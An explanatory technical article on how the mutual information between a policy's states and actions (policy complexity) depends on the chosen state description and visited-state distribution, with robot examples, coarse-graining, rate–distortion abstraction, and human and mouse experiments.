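# How the measured information between a policy's states and actions depends on the state description and the states visited

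## What state–action information measures and what must be specified first

A policy is a rule for choosing actions that assigns a probability π(a|s) to each available action a, given a description of the situation, called the state s. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, but psychologists also use it for people and animals. State–action information, I(S;A), is the mutual information between the state and the action, or the average number of bits of information the state provides about the action. It is zero when the agent's action probabilities are the same in every state, and it rises as the agent's actions depend more closely on the state. Much of the literature calls it policy complexity.

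State–action information depends on the states as well as the policy, though its name misleadingly suggests a property of the policy alone. The same policy can yield different figures if the analyst describes the states differently or if some states come up more often than others.

A small example makes the definitions easier to follow. A robot meets one object at a time. The object lies on the robot's left or on its right, half of the time each. It is also red or blue, half of the time each, and colour has nothing to do with side. The robot turns toward the object and ignores the colour. If the state is the pair of side and colour, there are four states and two actions:

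| State s | Weight d(s) | π(turn left given s) | π(turn right given s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, red | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| left, blue | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| right, red | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| right, blue | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

The weights d(s) form the visited-state distribution. They fix how much each state counts in the average.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Averaging the policy over the states gives the action marginal, which is how often the agent takes each action overall:

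m(a) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s)

The robot turns left half of the time and right half of the time, so m is 1/2 for both turns.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For the action it is H(A) = −Σₐ m(a) log₂ m(a). Someone who has to guess the robot's next turn without seeing the object faces a fair coin flip, and the formula gives 1 bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Papers differ on this, so it is worth checking before comparing two figures.) Conditional entropy, H(A|S), is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the state is known: −Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s). Someone who sees where the object is can predict the robot's turn perfectly, so here it is 0 bits. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

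I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Two other robots show why the subtraction matters. One always turns left, so its action entropy and state–action information are both zero. The other flips a coin at every encounter. Its H(A) is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions, but seeing the object does not help predict the turn, so H(A|S) is also 1 bit and I(S;A) is again zero. For a robot that turns toward the object nine times out of ten, H(A) is still 1 bit, but H(A|S) is about 0.47 bits, so I(S;A) is about 0.53 bits.

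There is a second route to the same number, and it is the one that most papers on policies take. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and it generally differs from D(Q‖P). *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as the difficulty of representing data from P with a coding scheme tailored to Q. Measured in bits, it is the average number of extra binary digits needed per outcome when using that scheme instead of one tailored to P.

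Now let P be the policy in one state and Q the action marginal. The result is a per-state divergence: how far the agent's behaviour in that state departs from its behaviour overall. In the state "left, red" the robot turns left for certain, against an overall frequency of one half, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The other three states give 1 bit as well. Averaging over the states yields state–action information:

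I(S;A) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/m(a)] = 1 bit

The two formulas agree because the logarithm of the ratio equals log₂ π(a|s) − log₂ m(a). The first term averages to −H(A|S). The second, including its minus sign, averages to H(A), because summing d(s)π(a|s) over the states gives m(a).

The notation hides something that matters a good deal for anyone computing the number. Writing out the marginal brings it into view:

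I(S;A) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / Σₛ′ d(s′) π(a|s′)]

The distribution d appears twice. It weights the states in the average outside the logarithm, and it sets the baseline inside the logarithm from which each state's divergence is measured. A state's divergence can therefore change when the agent visits other states more or less often, even if the agent's behavior in that state stays the same.

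Why use the marginal as the baseline at all, and not, say, equal probability for every action? Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, rely on a standard result: of all baselines that ignore the state, the marginal gives the smallest average divergence. For any other baseline q,

Σₛ d(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I(S;A) + D(m‖q)

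and the last term is never negative. Suppose an analyst wrongly believes that the robot turns left three quarters of the time. The divergence is then about 0.42 bits in the left-hand states and 2 bits in the right-hand ones. The average is 1.21 bits, an overstatement of 0.21.

This kind of error can arise in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026), where agents keep a running estimate of their own action frequencies. They shift this estimate slightly toward each action they take and use it to compute policy complexity. Any gap between the estimate and the true frequencies makes the expected value of the computed complexity higher than I(S;A).

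### The policy as a communication channel

In information theory, a channel takes in a message and puts out a possibly garbled version of it. A policy has the same form, with the state as input, the action as output, and π(a|s) as the probability of each action in each state. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, describe policies this way and call the mutual information between states and actions "policy complexity". Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, split the channel into an encoder that turns the state into an internal codeword and a second stage that maps the codeword to an action.

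The robot's input has an entropy of 2 bits because its four states are equally likely. One bit reaches the output, and the colour is lost.

The channel description corresponds to an actual communication problem. In *Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022), a decision-maker sees the situation and sends messages to a remote controller, which picks the actions without seeing the situation. Over a very long run of decisions, the lowest message rate that lets the controller reproduce the policy exactly is I(S;A) bits per decision. For the robot that turns toward the object nine times out of ten, that rate is 0.53 bits per encounter. The rate is below one bit because the controller only has to reproduce the right mixture of turns for each kind of situation, including the errors.

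As Liu and Gershman note, policy complexity also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 1 bit for two actions. The robot's simple rule, "turn toward the object", already reaches that maximum. "Complexity" here means only how much of the state's information ends up in the choice. Lai and Gershman distinguish it from the amount of data needed to learn a policy and the number of operations needed to run an algorithm, and the three need not increase together.

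### Why researchers use it as a proxy for complexity

People do not always pick the best action. One explanation is that tailoring each choice to the situation uses up limited mental resources, and cognitive scientists want to measure how much. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (Futrell, 2020) collects four reasons for using I(S;A), the mutual information between states and actions, as that measure.

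One reason concerns search time. An agent could draw candidate actions from its overall habits, m(a), and reject them until one suits the state. The lower the mutual information, the fewer draws it would need; the robot, at 1 bit, would need two on average. Another reason is that mutual information reflects how many bits an agent must store to remember the policy, or see to learn it. Futrell also points out that the trade-off between reward and information has the mathematical form of a free energy, a quantity that some theories of the brain take as basic. The last reason is Hick's law, the finding that decision time grows with the logarithm of the number of options. I(S;A) equals that logarithm when the agent has no prior preference among the options and the state fully determines the choice.

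The search-time argument assumes a particular mechanism, and an agent that chooses actions another way need not spend that time searching. Experiments must determine whether people have a similar delay. Lai and Gershman had 200 online participants learn which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants with higher policy complexity also responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67 across three tasks. That alone is weak evidence, since careful people might be both slower and more accurate. Stronger evidence is that participants' policy complexity fell under a tight time limit. Guessing would also have lowered it, but those whose complexity fell most also made more of one specific error, pressing a wrong key that they used often and that was correct for another image. The theory predicts this drift toward habitual actions, which uniform guessing would not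 produce.

Researchers who study trained agents like state–action information because they can estimate it from behaviour, without inspecting the network. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, recorded 10,000 games by each of 49 trained Atari-playing policies and estimated the mutual information between the action and the current screen, and how much information earlier screens added. Other researchers use the quantity in training. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) treats the mutual information between a function's input and output as the function's complexity and trains agents to use fewer bits. Wu and Sims subtract an information penalty from the reward at every step. In two small grid worlds, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff, larger penalties produced policies that had less state–action information and earned less reward.

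Researchers also study simplicity because they are concerned about what agents learn to pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts competently in new environments but toward a goal its designers did not intend. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) shows that an idealised learner can prefer a simpler policy to a better-performing one, and links this to goal misgeneralisation. If training favours simple policies, a measure of simplicity would be useful, and I(S;A) is a natural candidate. However, it is a poor guide to the agent's goal, because a robot that turned away from every object would also score exactly 1 bit.

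### What a report of the number has to state

A figure for I(S;A) has a definite meaning only once the reader knows three things.

- The policy, including any randomness added at test time. The Atari agents of Dann and colleagues took a random action 5% of the time, and their figures describe the policy with that noise in it. The baseline robot turns toward the object without fail.
- The state variable. For the robot it is side and colour together. For Wu and Sims it is the agent's grid cell. For the main figure of Dann and colleagues it is the latest screen, although the network itself received the last four.
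- The distribution over states. The robot's four states have equal weight. Wu and Sims average over the states that the trained agent visits in 100 evaluation episodes. Leibfried and Grau-Moya mention two common choices, the states stored in a replay memory (a log of past experience that the learner trains on) and the long-run frequencies under the current policy, and these can differ.

The complete statement for the robot is therefore that the state–action information is 1 bit for the policy "always turn toward the object", when the state consists of side and colour and all four combinations are equally frequent.

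Several other quantities have names that are easy to confuse with this one. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) define "policy information capacity" as the mutual information between a policy's parameters and the reward it collects in an episode. They compute it by running many randomly chosen policies, and it measures how hard a task is. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment it is optimal for. They prove that it reveals n log m bits when there are n states and m actions and every possible environment is equally likely beforehand. For four states and two actions this is 4 bits, whereas I(S;A) can never exceed 1 bit with two actions. The results are compatible because Harwood and colleagues treat the environment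 as unknown and the whole policy as evidence about it, while in I(S;A) the policy is fixed and the only unknown is which state the agent is in.

Elliott and colleagues also use the term "policy complexity", but for the local learning coefficient, which they estimate from the shape of the reward shortfall around a network's parameters. Early in training, their maze agent moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is, so its state–action information is exactly zero even though its learning coefficient averages about 28.

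## Merging and splitting states

So far the robot's state has consisted of side and colour. Another analyst might record only the side, or only the colour, or add the time of day. Coarse-graining merges states by replacing each state s with a function φ(s) that takes the same value for several states. Merging can lower state–action information or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Splitting states reverses a merge, so it can raise the information or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

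### How much information a merger loses

Someone who sees only the merged state z = φ(s) sees the agent follow an average policy. The average runs over the states in the group, each weighted by how often it occurs:

π̄(a|z) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s) / Σₛ d(s), with both sums over the states that φ maps to z

Merging leaves the action marginal m(a) as it was, since the agent still takes each action equally often. For every state and action, the logarithm inside the mutual information then splits into two parts:

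log₂ [π(a|s)/m(a)] = log₂ [π(a|s)/π̄(a|z)] + log₂ [π̄(a|z)/m(a)]

Averaging both sides over states and actions gives

I(S;A) = Σₛ d(s) D(π(·|s)‖π̄(·|φ(s))) + I(φ(S);A)

The sum on the right is the conditional mutual information I(S;A|φ(S)), which is what the full state still reveals about the action to someone who already knows the merged state. It is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative. Therefore

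I(φ(S);A) ≤ I(S;A), and the loss is exactly I(S;A|φ(S))

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. It also holds when φ is partly random, as with a noisy sensor.

Dann and colleagues used only the latest screen as the state, although their Atari networks received four screens. The latest screen is a function of those four, so by the inequality its true mutual information with the actions cannot exceed that of the full input. The difference is the conditional term, which here is the information that the three earlier screens add.

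Merging states does not reduce the measured information when every divergence in the sum is zero wherever d(s) is positive. This means the policy must have the same action probabilities in all the visited states that are merged together. A description that meets this condition is action-sufficient. The coarsest such description merges two states exactly when their action probabilities are identical. For the baseline robot, it has two groups, left and right.

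### Testing a proposed merger

The formula doubles as a test:

1. List the states in each proposed group and drop those that the agent never visits.
2. Average the action probabilities within the group, weighting each state by d(s).
3. Compute the divergence from each state's own policy to that average.
4. Multiply each divergence by d(s) and add them all up. The total is the number of bits lost.

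Suppose a robot turns toward red objects and tosses a coin to choose left or right when the object is blue. If all four combinations of side and colour are equally common, its state–action information is 0.5 bits. Dropping colour from the state description merges the red and blue states on each side. For objects on the left, the average policy turns left three quarters of the time. The original policy's divergence from this average is 0.415 bits for red objects and 0.208 bits for blue ones, and the values are the same for objects on the right. The merger therefore loses the average of these divergences, 0.311 bits, and leaves 0.189 bits.

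The information lost by merging states depends on how often those states occur. If only one object in a hundred is blue, dropping the colour from the state description loses about 0.035 bits out of 0.99. If blue objects never turn up, dropping it loses nothing, even though the robot would treat a blue object differently if it met one.

The loss estimated from a finite record of behaviour is usually above zero even when the true loss is zero, because the observed action frequencies in two states rarely match exactly. For the robot that turns toward the object nine times out of ten whatever its colour, the estimated loss from 100 encounters would be about 0.014 bits on average. A simple check is to repeatedly shuffle the colour labels among encounters on the same side, recompute the loss each time, and see whether the original estimate is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones.

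### A feature can be informative without being used

The baseline robot always turns toward the object and ignores its colour. If 90% of the objects on the left are red and 90% of those on the right are blue, the policy table stays the same.

| State variable | Colour independent of side | Colour matches side 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Side and colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Side | 1 bit | 1 bit |
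| Colour | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |

The last figure is the 1 bit of uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains once the colour is known. A red object lies on the left 90% of the time, so the robot turns left for 90% of red objects. The information is therefore 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p. The figure would be the same if the robot had no colour sensor.

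The average policy π̄(turn left given red) is what changed between the two columns, rising from 0.5 to 0.9. A policy over merged states depends on both the agent and which states occur together, so it can change even when the agent does not. An analyst who has recorded only the colour therefore cannot conclude that the robot responds to it. Testing this would require an experiment that breaks the correlation.

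A policy can also depend on a feature that, by itself, gives 0 bits about the action. Suppose another robot turns toward red objects and away from blue ones, with all four combinations of side and colour equally common. Side alone gives 0 bits about whether the robot turns left or right, and so does colour alone, but together they give 1 bit. An analyst who tested the two features one at a time would wrongly discard both.

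### What splitting adds

Adding a feature F to the state changes the figure by the same kind of conditional term:

I(S,F;A) = I(S;A) + I(F;A|S)

Adding a feature to the state description raises the measured information only if the feature helps to predict the action among encounters that the old description treated as identical. A feature that the policy ignores adds nothing if it is independent of everything else. Even a correlated one adds nothing if the old description already contains everything the policy uses, which is why adding colour to a description that contains side leaves the measured information at 1 bit in both columns of the table.

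The measured information between states and actions can stay the same while the learning problem gets much harder. In one experiment in Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), all the cells of a small grid world shared one of four colours, and an added action changed that colour at random. The colour affected neither the rewards nor the agent's movements, but it multiplied the number of states by four. Learners that merged equivalent states found good policies sooner than those that didn't, whereas in a grid world without the colours, the same kind of merging made almost no difference. A policy that ignores the colour would have the same state–action information in either version of the grid world.

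The measured information also depends on whether the state includes the source of the policy's randomness. A robot that tosses a coin at every encounter has 0 bits of state–action information. But software usually produces coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator, a program that starts from a seed and computes each number from a stored value. If the analyst counts that stored value as part of the state, the state determines the toss and the figure rises to 1 bit. For the robot that is right nine times out of ten, the figure rises from 0.531 bits to 1 bit. The arithmetic is correct in both descriptions. Analysts who want to know how far actions depend on the situation normally leave the generator out of the state and treat its output as the policy's own randomness, but this is a choice, and a report of the figure should state it.

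Splitting states can raise I(S;A) only as far as the action entropy H(A). I(S;A) reaches this limit once the description determines the action, because H(A|S) is then zero, and adding further details doesn't change it. A deterministic policy therefore scores H(A) under every description fine enough to determine its actions, so its score depends only on how often the agent takes each action. The robot that turns toward every object and the robot that turns toward red and away from blue both score 1 bit, though the first needs one feature and the second needs two. A deterministic rule that picks one of two actions 1% of the time scores 0.08 bits, however complex the rule is.

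The estimated information can reach its maximum, H(A), by accident. If an analyst numbers the encounters and includes the number in the state, every state occurs only once. The record then contains one action per state, so the estimated H(A|S) is zero, and even a policy that chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin appears to have about 1 bit of information between its states and actions. Very finely measured positions or camera images that never repeat cause the same overestimate.

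### Do people treat equivalent states alike?

Economists have tested a closely related theory, rational inattention, on people. It holds that people choose how much to learn before acting by weighing better decisions against the cost of information. In its most popular version, the Shannon model, this cost is a constant times the mutual information between the state and what the person learns. Learning more about the state than which action to take raises the cost without improving the decision, so the person learns only that, and the cost is the constant times I(S;A).

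Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, studied a broad class of costs, those equal to the expected change in some convex function of a person's beliefs. They proved that only Shannon costs in this class always produce a property they call invariance under compression. Suppose there are three states and two actions. Action a pays 1 in the first two states and 0 in the third, and action b pays the reverse. The first two states are payoff-equivalent, since each action pays the same in both. Invariance requires the person to choose a equally often in these two states, and to make the same choices if all their probability moves onto either one.

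The split derived above explains this. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, explains it with a screen of 100 red and blue balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red with equal probability. A person can accept or refuse a prize that gains them a fixed amount if most balls are blue and loses them the same amount if most are red. Suppose they accept with probability 0.95 at 40 red balls, 0.65 at 49, 0.35 at 51 and 0.05 at 60. Their choices carry 0.390 bits about the number of red balls. If they instead accept with probability 0.8 whenever blue is in the majority and 0.2 otherwise, they earn the same on average, but their choices carry only 0.278 bits. The difference of 0.112 bits is I(S;A|φ(S)), where φ merges states with the same majority colour. Under Shannon costs, the person should stop distinguishing between these merged states, because doing so adds to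 the cost without raising the payoff.

The prediction seems odd because 40 red balls are plainly easier to tell from 60 than 49 are from 51. Dean and Neligh (2018) tested it in the fourth experiment of *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. Twenty-three students saw screens of 100 balls and chose between two actions. One paid $10 if the number of red balls was in the lower half of the possible range, and the other paid $10 if it was in the upper half. The problem had four versions, with between 8 and 20 equally likely numbers of red balls centred around 50. The narrowest range was 47 to 54 and the widest was 41 to 60. Each student faced each version 50 times, with no time limit, so they could have counted the balls.

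The students' accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points for each ball of distance from the threshold of 50 (P < 0.001). They found 60 red balls easier to tell from 50 than 51 was, although the extra distance did not change the payoffs.

The failure seems to depend on the task. In an earlier version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2017) also reported a task in which 24 people found the most common letter in a grid and judged whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points per letter of distance from N (P = 0.694). This makes sense if the difficulty lies in perception, because letters that are neighbours in the alphabet need not look alike. The two groups are small, with 23 and 24 people, but the contrast between them is in the expected direction.

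In the published version of their paper, Dean and Neligh (2023) describe their data as inconsistent with costs that are linear in Shannon entropy. The distance effect is also inconsistent with nonlinear costs that depend only on I(S;A) and rise with it. Averaging a person's behaviour across payoff-equivalent states keeps the expected payoff the same and lowers I(S;A), so any such cost would predict equal treatment of those states. Dean and Neligh got a better fit by letting the cost depend on which states a person has to tell apart, with a higher cost for separating similar states.

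A different curve might help with a second failure, which is that people respond less to rewards than the model with linear Shannon costs predicts. In another of the experiments, with 52 participants, a correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points toward the chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose only from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Under the model, someone who was right 67% of the time at 5 points would be right practically always at 95. Averaging over different people could produce some of this weak response, but it also appeared within individuals. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the model predicts and 8 a stronger one.

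I(S;A) is still a valid description of what people did. The mutual information between the number of red balls and the choice is well defined however much effort the choice took, and it obeys the data processing inequality. The distance effect means that majority colour, the payoff-relevant state, is not an action-sufficient description for these students. A researcher who recorded only majority colour would understate how far their choices depended on the screen, just as 0.278 bits understates 0.390 in the example. I(S;A) is a doubtful measure of effort, though, since two people with the same mutual information may have worked unequally hard.

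### Building coarse states by compression

Exact mergers are rare when a policy is partly random. Suppose a robot turns toward nearby objects 95% of the time and toward distant ones 85% of the time, and that the two kinds of object are equally common. Near and far are strictly different states, but merging them loses only 0.02 bits, which most analysts would accept. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression, gives a systematic way to choose which distinctions to give up.

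Abel applies it to an agent that learns from an expert. If the expert is deterministic, one merged state per action is enough to reproduce the expert's choices. A stochastic expert has no such description, and one that is too coarse can also make learning harder, so Abel looks for a compromise. The method chooses the coarse state Z to minimise

I(S;Z) + β Σₛ d(s) D(π(·|s)‖π̄(·|φ(s)))

The first term, the rate, measures how much information the coarse state retains about the original. If φ assigns each state to a single group, the rate equals the entropy H(Z). The second term, the distortion, equals the information lost, I(S;A|φ(S)), when π̄ is the group's average policy. The number β is the penalty per lost bit. The algorithm assigns states to groups, recomputes the groups' weights and average policies, and repeats until nothing changes. It may find only a local optimum.

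For the baseline robot, the method minimises a quantity that equals 2 if it keeps all four states, 1 if it keeps only the side, and β if it merges everything. It therefore keeps the side if β is above 1 and merges everything if β is below 1. It never keeps the colour, whatever the value of β, because the side alone preserves all the information about the action.

The weights d(s) enter both terms, so the coarse states depend on the source distribution as well as on the policy. An example is the robot that turns toward the object nine times out of ten, with colour left out and β set to 2.5. If left and right are equally common, the two terms sum to 1 when left and right are kept apart and 2.5 × 0.531 = 1.33 when they are merged, so the method keeps them apart. With the same policy and β, but only one object in a hundred on the right, the sums are 0.081 and 2.5 × 0.025 = 0.062, so the method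 merges them.

Abel bases the source distribution on how often the expert reaches each state, with later visits counting for less. A learner that behaves differently will visit the states in different proportions. Abel makes a similar point about learning with merged states in general. As the learner's policy changes, the weights of the states within each group change too, and so does the merged problem the learner faces.

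Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proposes adjusting the coarseness during learning. The agent starts with a very coarse description and plans within it. Once the remaining planning error is about as small as the error caused by the coarse description, the method raises β and moves to a finer description. Unlike Abel's distortion, the distortion here compares situations by their immediate reward and by where they lead. The method compresses actions along with states.

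In Four Rooms, a standard navigation test, the first description that supported an optimal policy retained the equivalent of 37% of the states and 86% of the actions. In Taxi, where picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in certain places, it retained the equivalent of 67% of the states and 24% of the actions. An exact method that merged only states with the same rewards and transitions for every action found no states to merge in either test. These percentages come from the information that the coarse description retains about the original states and actions, so they are not estimates of I(S;A). In the baseline robot example, side retains only one of the state's 2 bits but all of the information about the action.

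Rosas's percentages also depend on how states and actions are weighted. The method accepts any weighting, including one based on how often an agent meets each state and action, but the experiments weight all of them equally. Rosas shows that if the least common state has weight w, the worst distortion in any state can be as large as the average divided by w, and that there is no limit on the distortion in a state with zero weight. The same bound applies to the bits lost in a merger. If the nine-times-out-of-ten robot meets right-hand objects once in a hundred encounters, merging the two sides loses 0.025 bits on average, but the robot's policy in the right-hand state diverges from the merged policy by 2.4 bits.

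## Hidden causes, observations and internal representations

In most of the examples so far, the robot saw correctly where the object was. Real sensors make mistakes, and a real agent usually turns its sensor readings into some internal code before it acts. An analyst therefore has to decide where along the path from the world to the action to take the state from. There are four usual candidates:

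| State variable | For the robot | What I(S;A) then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full world state | Side, colour, distance, lighting and everything else in the scene | How far actions depend on the situation as a whole |
| Hidden cause, W | The side the object is really on | How far actions depend on one feature of the world |
| Observation, O | The side the sensor reports | How far actions depend on the input |
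| Internal representation, Z | The values in one layer of the robot's network | How far actions depend on what the network has encoded |

The world state and the observation are sometimes the same variable, as in Wu and Sims, where agents receive their exact grid cell. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Its agents train in environments with many levels. The full state combines the identity of the level with everything that changes during play, but the agent receives only an observation, which a network turns into a representation.

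One of their examples is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. Suppose 10% of the parts are defective in one level and 50% in another, and the agent inspects equally many parts in each and never makes a mistake. It rejects 30% of all parts, and the observation determines each decision, so I(O;A) = h(0.3) = 0.881 bits. The level alone gives 0.147 bits about the action. The smallest representation that supports this policy has two values, one for each action, and I(Z;A) is again 0.881 bits.

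Even that tiny representation carries 0.147 bits about the level, because "reject" is more common where there are more defects. Garcin and colleagues use the information between the representation and the level to gauge how easily a network could overfit to its training levels. They gave an agent one network for choosing actions and another for predicting rewards. Compared with a single shared network, this information was 20% lower in the action network and 35% higher in the reward network. It can't replace I(W;A), because a network can encode the level without the agent's actions depending on it.

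### The chain from world to action

For an agent without memory, the variables form a chain:

W → O → Z → A

Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Someone who knows the observation therefore learns nothing more about the action from the hidden cause, so adding W to O leaves the information at I(O;A). Adding O to W must give the same total:

I(O;A) = I(W;A) + I(O;A|W)

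The same step with O, Z and A gives

I(Z;A) = I(O;A) + I(Z;A|O)

The conditional terms cannot be negative, so

I(W;A) ≤ I(O;A) ≤ I(Z;A)

This is the data processing inequality again, with a sensor and an encoder doing the work that merging did before.

The gap between I(W;A) and I(O;A) measures how much the action depends on variation in the observation that W does not determine. The gap is zero when W determines the observation. This is true if W is a full world state that includes the sensor's noise, but usually not if W is only the side the object is on. The gap is also zero if the policy ignores the remaining variation, such as a changing background in a camera image.

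The gap between I(O;A) and I(Z;A) is zero when Z is a deterministic function of O, as in an ordinary network layer with no added randomness. In that case, an analyst who only wants to know how strongly the actions depend on the input has nothing to gain from opening up the network. In *Robust Predictable Control*, by contrast, the encoder draws Z at random from a distribution that depends on the input, so I(Z;A) can be larger than I(O;A). The method also relies on a different consequence of the chain, I(O;A) ≤ I(O;Z). Limiting the information that enters the representation also limits how much can reach the action. (For continuous representations without noise, I(O;Z) can be infinite, and the limit is then useless.)

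I(Z;A) can be high even when an agent barely responds to the world, because Z may be mostly noise. In *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe language-model agents whose written reasoning still varies but no longer depends much on the input. They distinguish how much the reasoning varies for the same input from how much information it carries about the input. If an agent's actions follow such reasoning closely, I(Z;A) will be high and I(O;A) low.

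### A sensor that is wrong one time in ten

Suppose the object is equally often on the left and on the right, the robot's sensor reports the wrong side 10% of the time, and the robot always turns toward the reported side. The observation determines the turn, so I(O;A) = 1 bit. The robot turns toward the true side only 90% of the time, so for the same policy I(W;A) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits.

A robot with a perfect sensor and a careless policy would give the same result for the true side:

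| Robot | Sensor reports wrong side | Policy disobeys the report | I(O;A) | I(W;A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 10% | 0% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| Some of each | 5% | 5.6% | 0.690 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Careless policy | 0% | 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

All three robots turn toward the object nine times out of ten. If an analyst has recorded only the true side and the turn, the three records will have the same statistics however long they are, so the analyst can't work out which robot produced which record. The information between the true side and the turn is 0 bits for a robot that always obeys a useless sensor, and also for a robot that has a perfect sensor but chooses its turn by tossing a coin. An analyst who finds little information between a hidden cause and the actions therefore can't tell whether the sensor is poor or the policy makes little use of it.

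Separating them takes another measurement. The simplest is to log the sensor's reports and compute I(O;A) directly. If that is impossible, the analyst can test the sensor on its own. Suppose it errs with probability e, and the robot turns the wrong way with probability t. The policy then disobeys the report with probability

r = (t − e) / (1 − 2e)

provided that the two kinds of error are independent and equally common on both sides. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the turn is wrong 26% of the time, then r is 20%. Here I(W;A) is 0.173 bits and I(O;A) is 0.278 bits, so even with a perfect sensor this policy would be far from its 1-bit maximum.

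Researchers can also change the sensor and hold the policy fixed. Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move a robotic arm to a target, froze its policy, and ran it for another 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began adding random noise to its observations. The measured state–action information fell sharply although the policy had not changed. In a separate run, adding noise to the actions left this information largely intact.

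Reid and colleagues propose using this pattern to distinguish sensor faults from actuator faults, and their experiment gives this some support. Distinguishing a sensor fault from a fault in the policy itself would be harder, because a policy that starts ignoring good readings can lower the same figure. The estimates are probably too high, because each used only 2,000 steps for 1,000 possible states and 343 possible actions. This error may differ before and after the noise starts.

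### Agents with memory

The chain assumes that the agent's current observation is its only source of information about the world, but memory can be another. Suppose the object stays in place while the robot takes three readings, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The robot then turns toward the side that most of the readings indicated.

It now turns the wrong way only 2.8% of the time, so I(W;A) is 0.816 bits. If O is the latest reading, the turn matches O only 91% of the time, so I(O;A) is 0.564 bits. The action then shares more information with the world than with the observation, which is impossible in the chain above. If O is the whole history of readings, the inequality holds again, because the three readings together determine the turn and I(O;A) is 1 bit.

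The difference can be larger still. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing repeatedly between two options while a hidden state switched at random. The models that best explained their choices updated beliefs about this state from experience. If every trial in such a task looks the same, the current observation gives 0 bits about the choice, but the choice can carry a good deal of information about the hidden state.

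Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, uses the term "behavioural dependency" for actions that vary with an agent's internal information while its observations stay fixed. A figure based only on the current observation includes none of this variation.

### What counted as the state for the mice

In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak (2024) looked for a biological form of the information penalty. Dopamine neurons respond more strongly to rewards that are better than expected. Gershman and Lak suggested that the brain subtracts a penalty for complex policies from this signal, which would steer learning toward simpler policies.

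Gershman and Lak used recordings from five mice over 55 sessions. On each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right at varying contrast, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earned water. Gershman and Lak treated the displayed stimulus as the state, which had nine possible values, and estimated the policy separately for each session. They defined the policy cost of a choice as log [P(a|s)/P(a)], whose average is the policy complexity, I(S;A). The mice came close to the highest reward possible at their measured complexity, with a median deviation of 3.1%. Dopamine responses to the outcome were lower when the choice had a higher policy cost, even after controlling for the amount of water and the average value of the chosen action.

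The mice, however, had to act on what they perceived, which could differ from what was on the screen. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (Lak, Okun and colleagues, 2020), which reports the original experiment, models the percept as the true contrast plus random noise. In this model, the mouse uses the percept to estimate how likely each side is to be correct, multiplies this by the value it has learned for that side, and picks the side with the larger result.

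As a hypothetical example, suppose the learned values are equal, faint and strong patterns are equally common on each side, and a mouse correctly reports 60% of the faint patterns and 95% of the strong ones.

| State variable | I(S;A) |
|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 0.231 bits |
| Displayed stimulus, meaning side and contrast | 0.371 bits |
| Percept | 1 bit |

When the state is defined as the stimulus, the low measured information between states and actions could mean either that the mouse follows a loose rule or that it sees poorly. Gershman and Lak's general account allows for both, since it attributes limited performance to bottlenecks in the senses as well as in memory. The mouse's behaviour does not show how much each contributes. Lak and colleagues report that replacing the strict choice rule with a partly random one made no substantial difference to their results.

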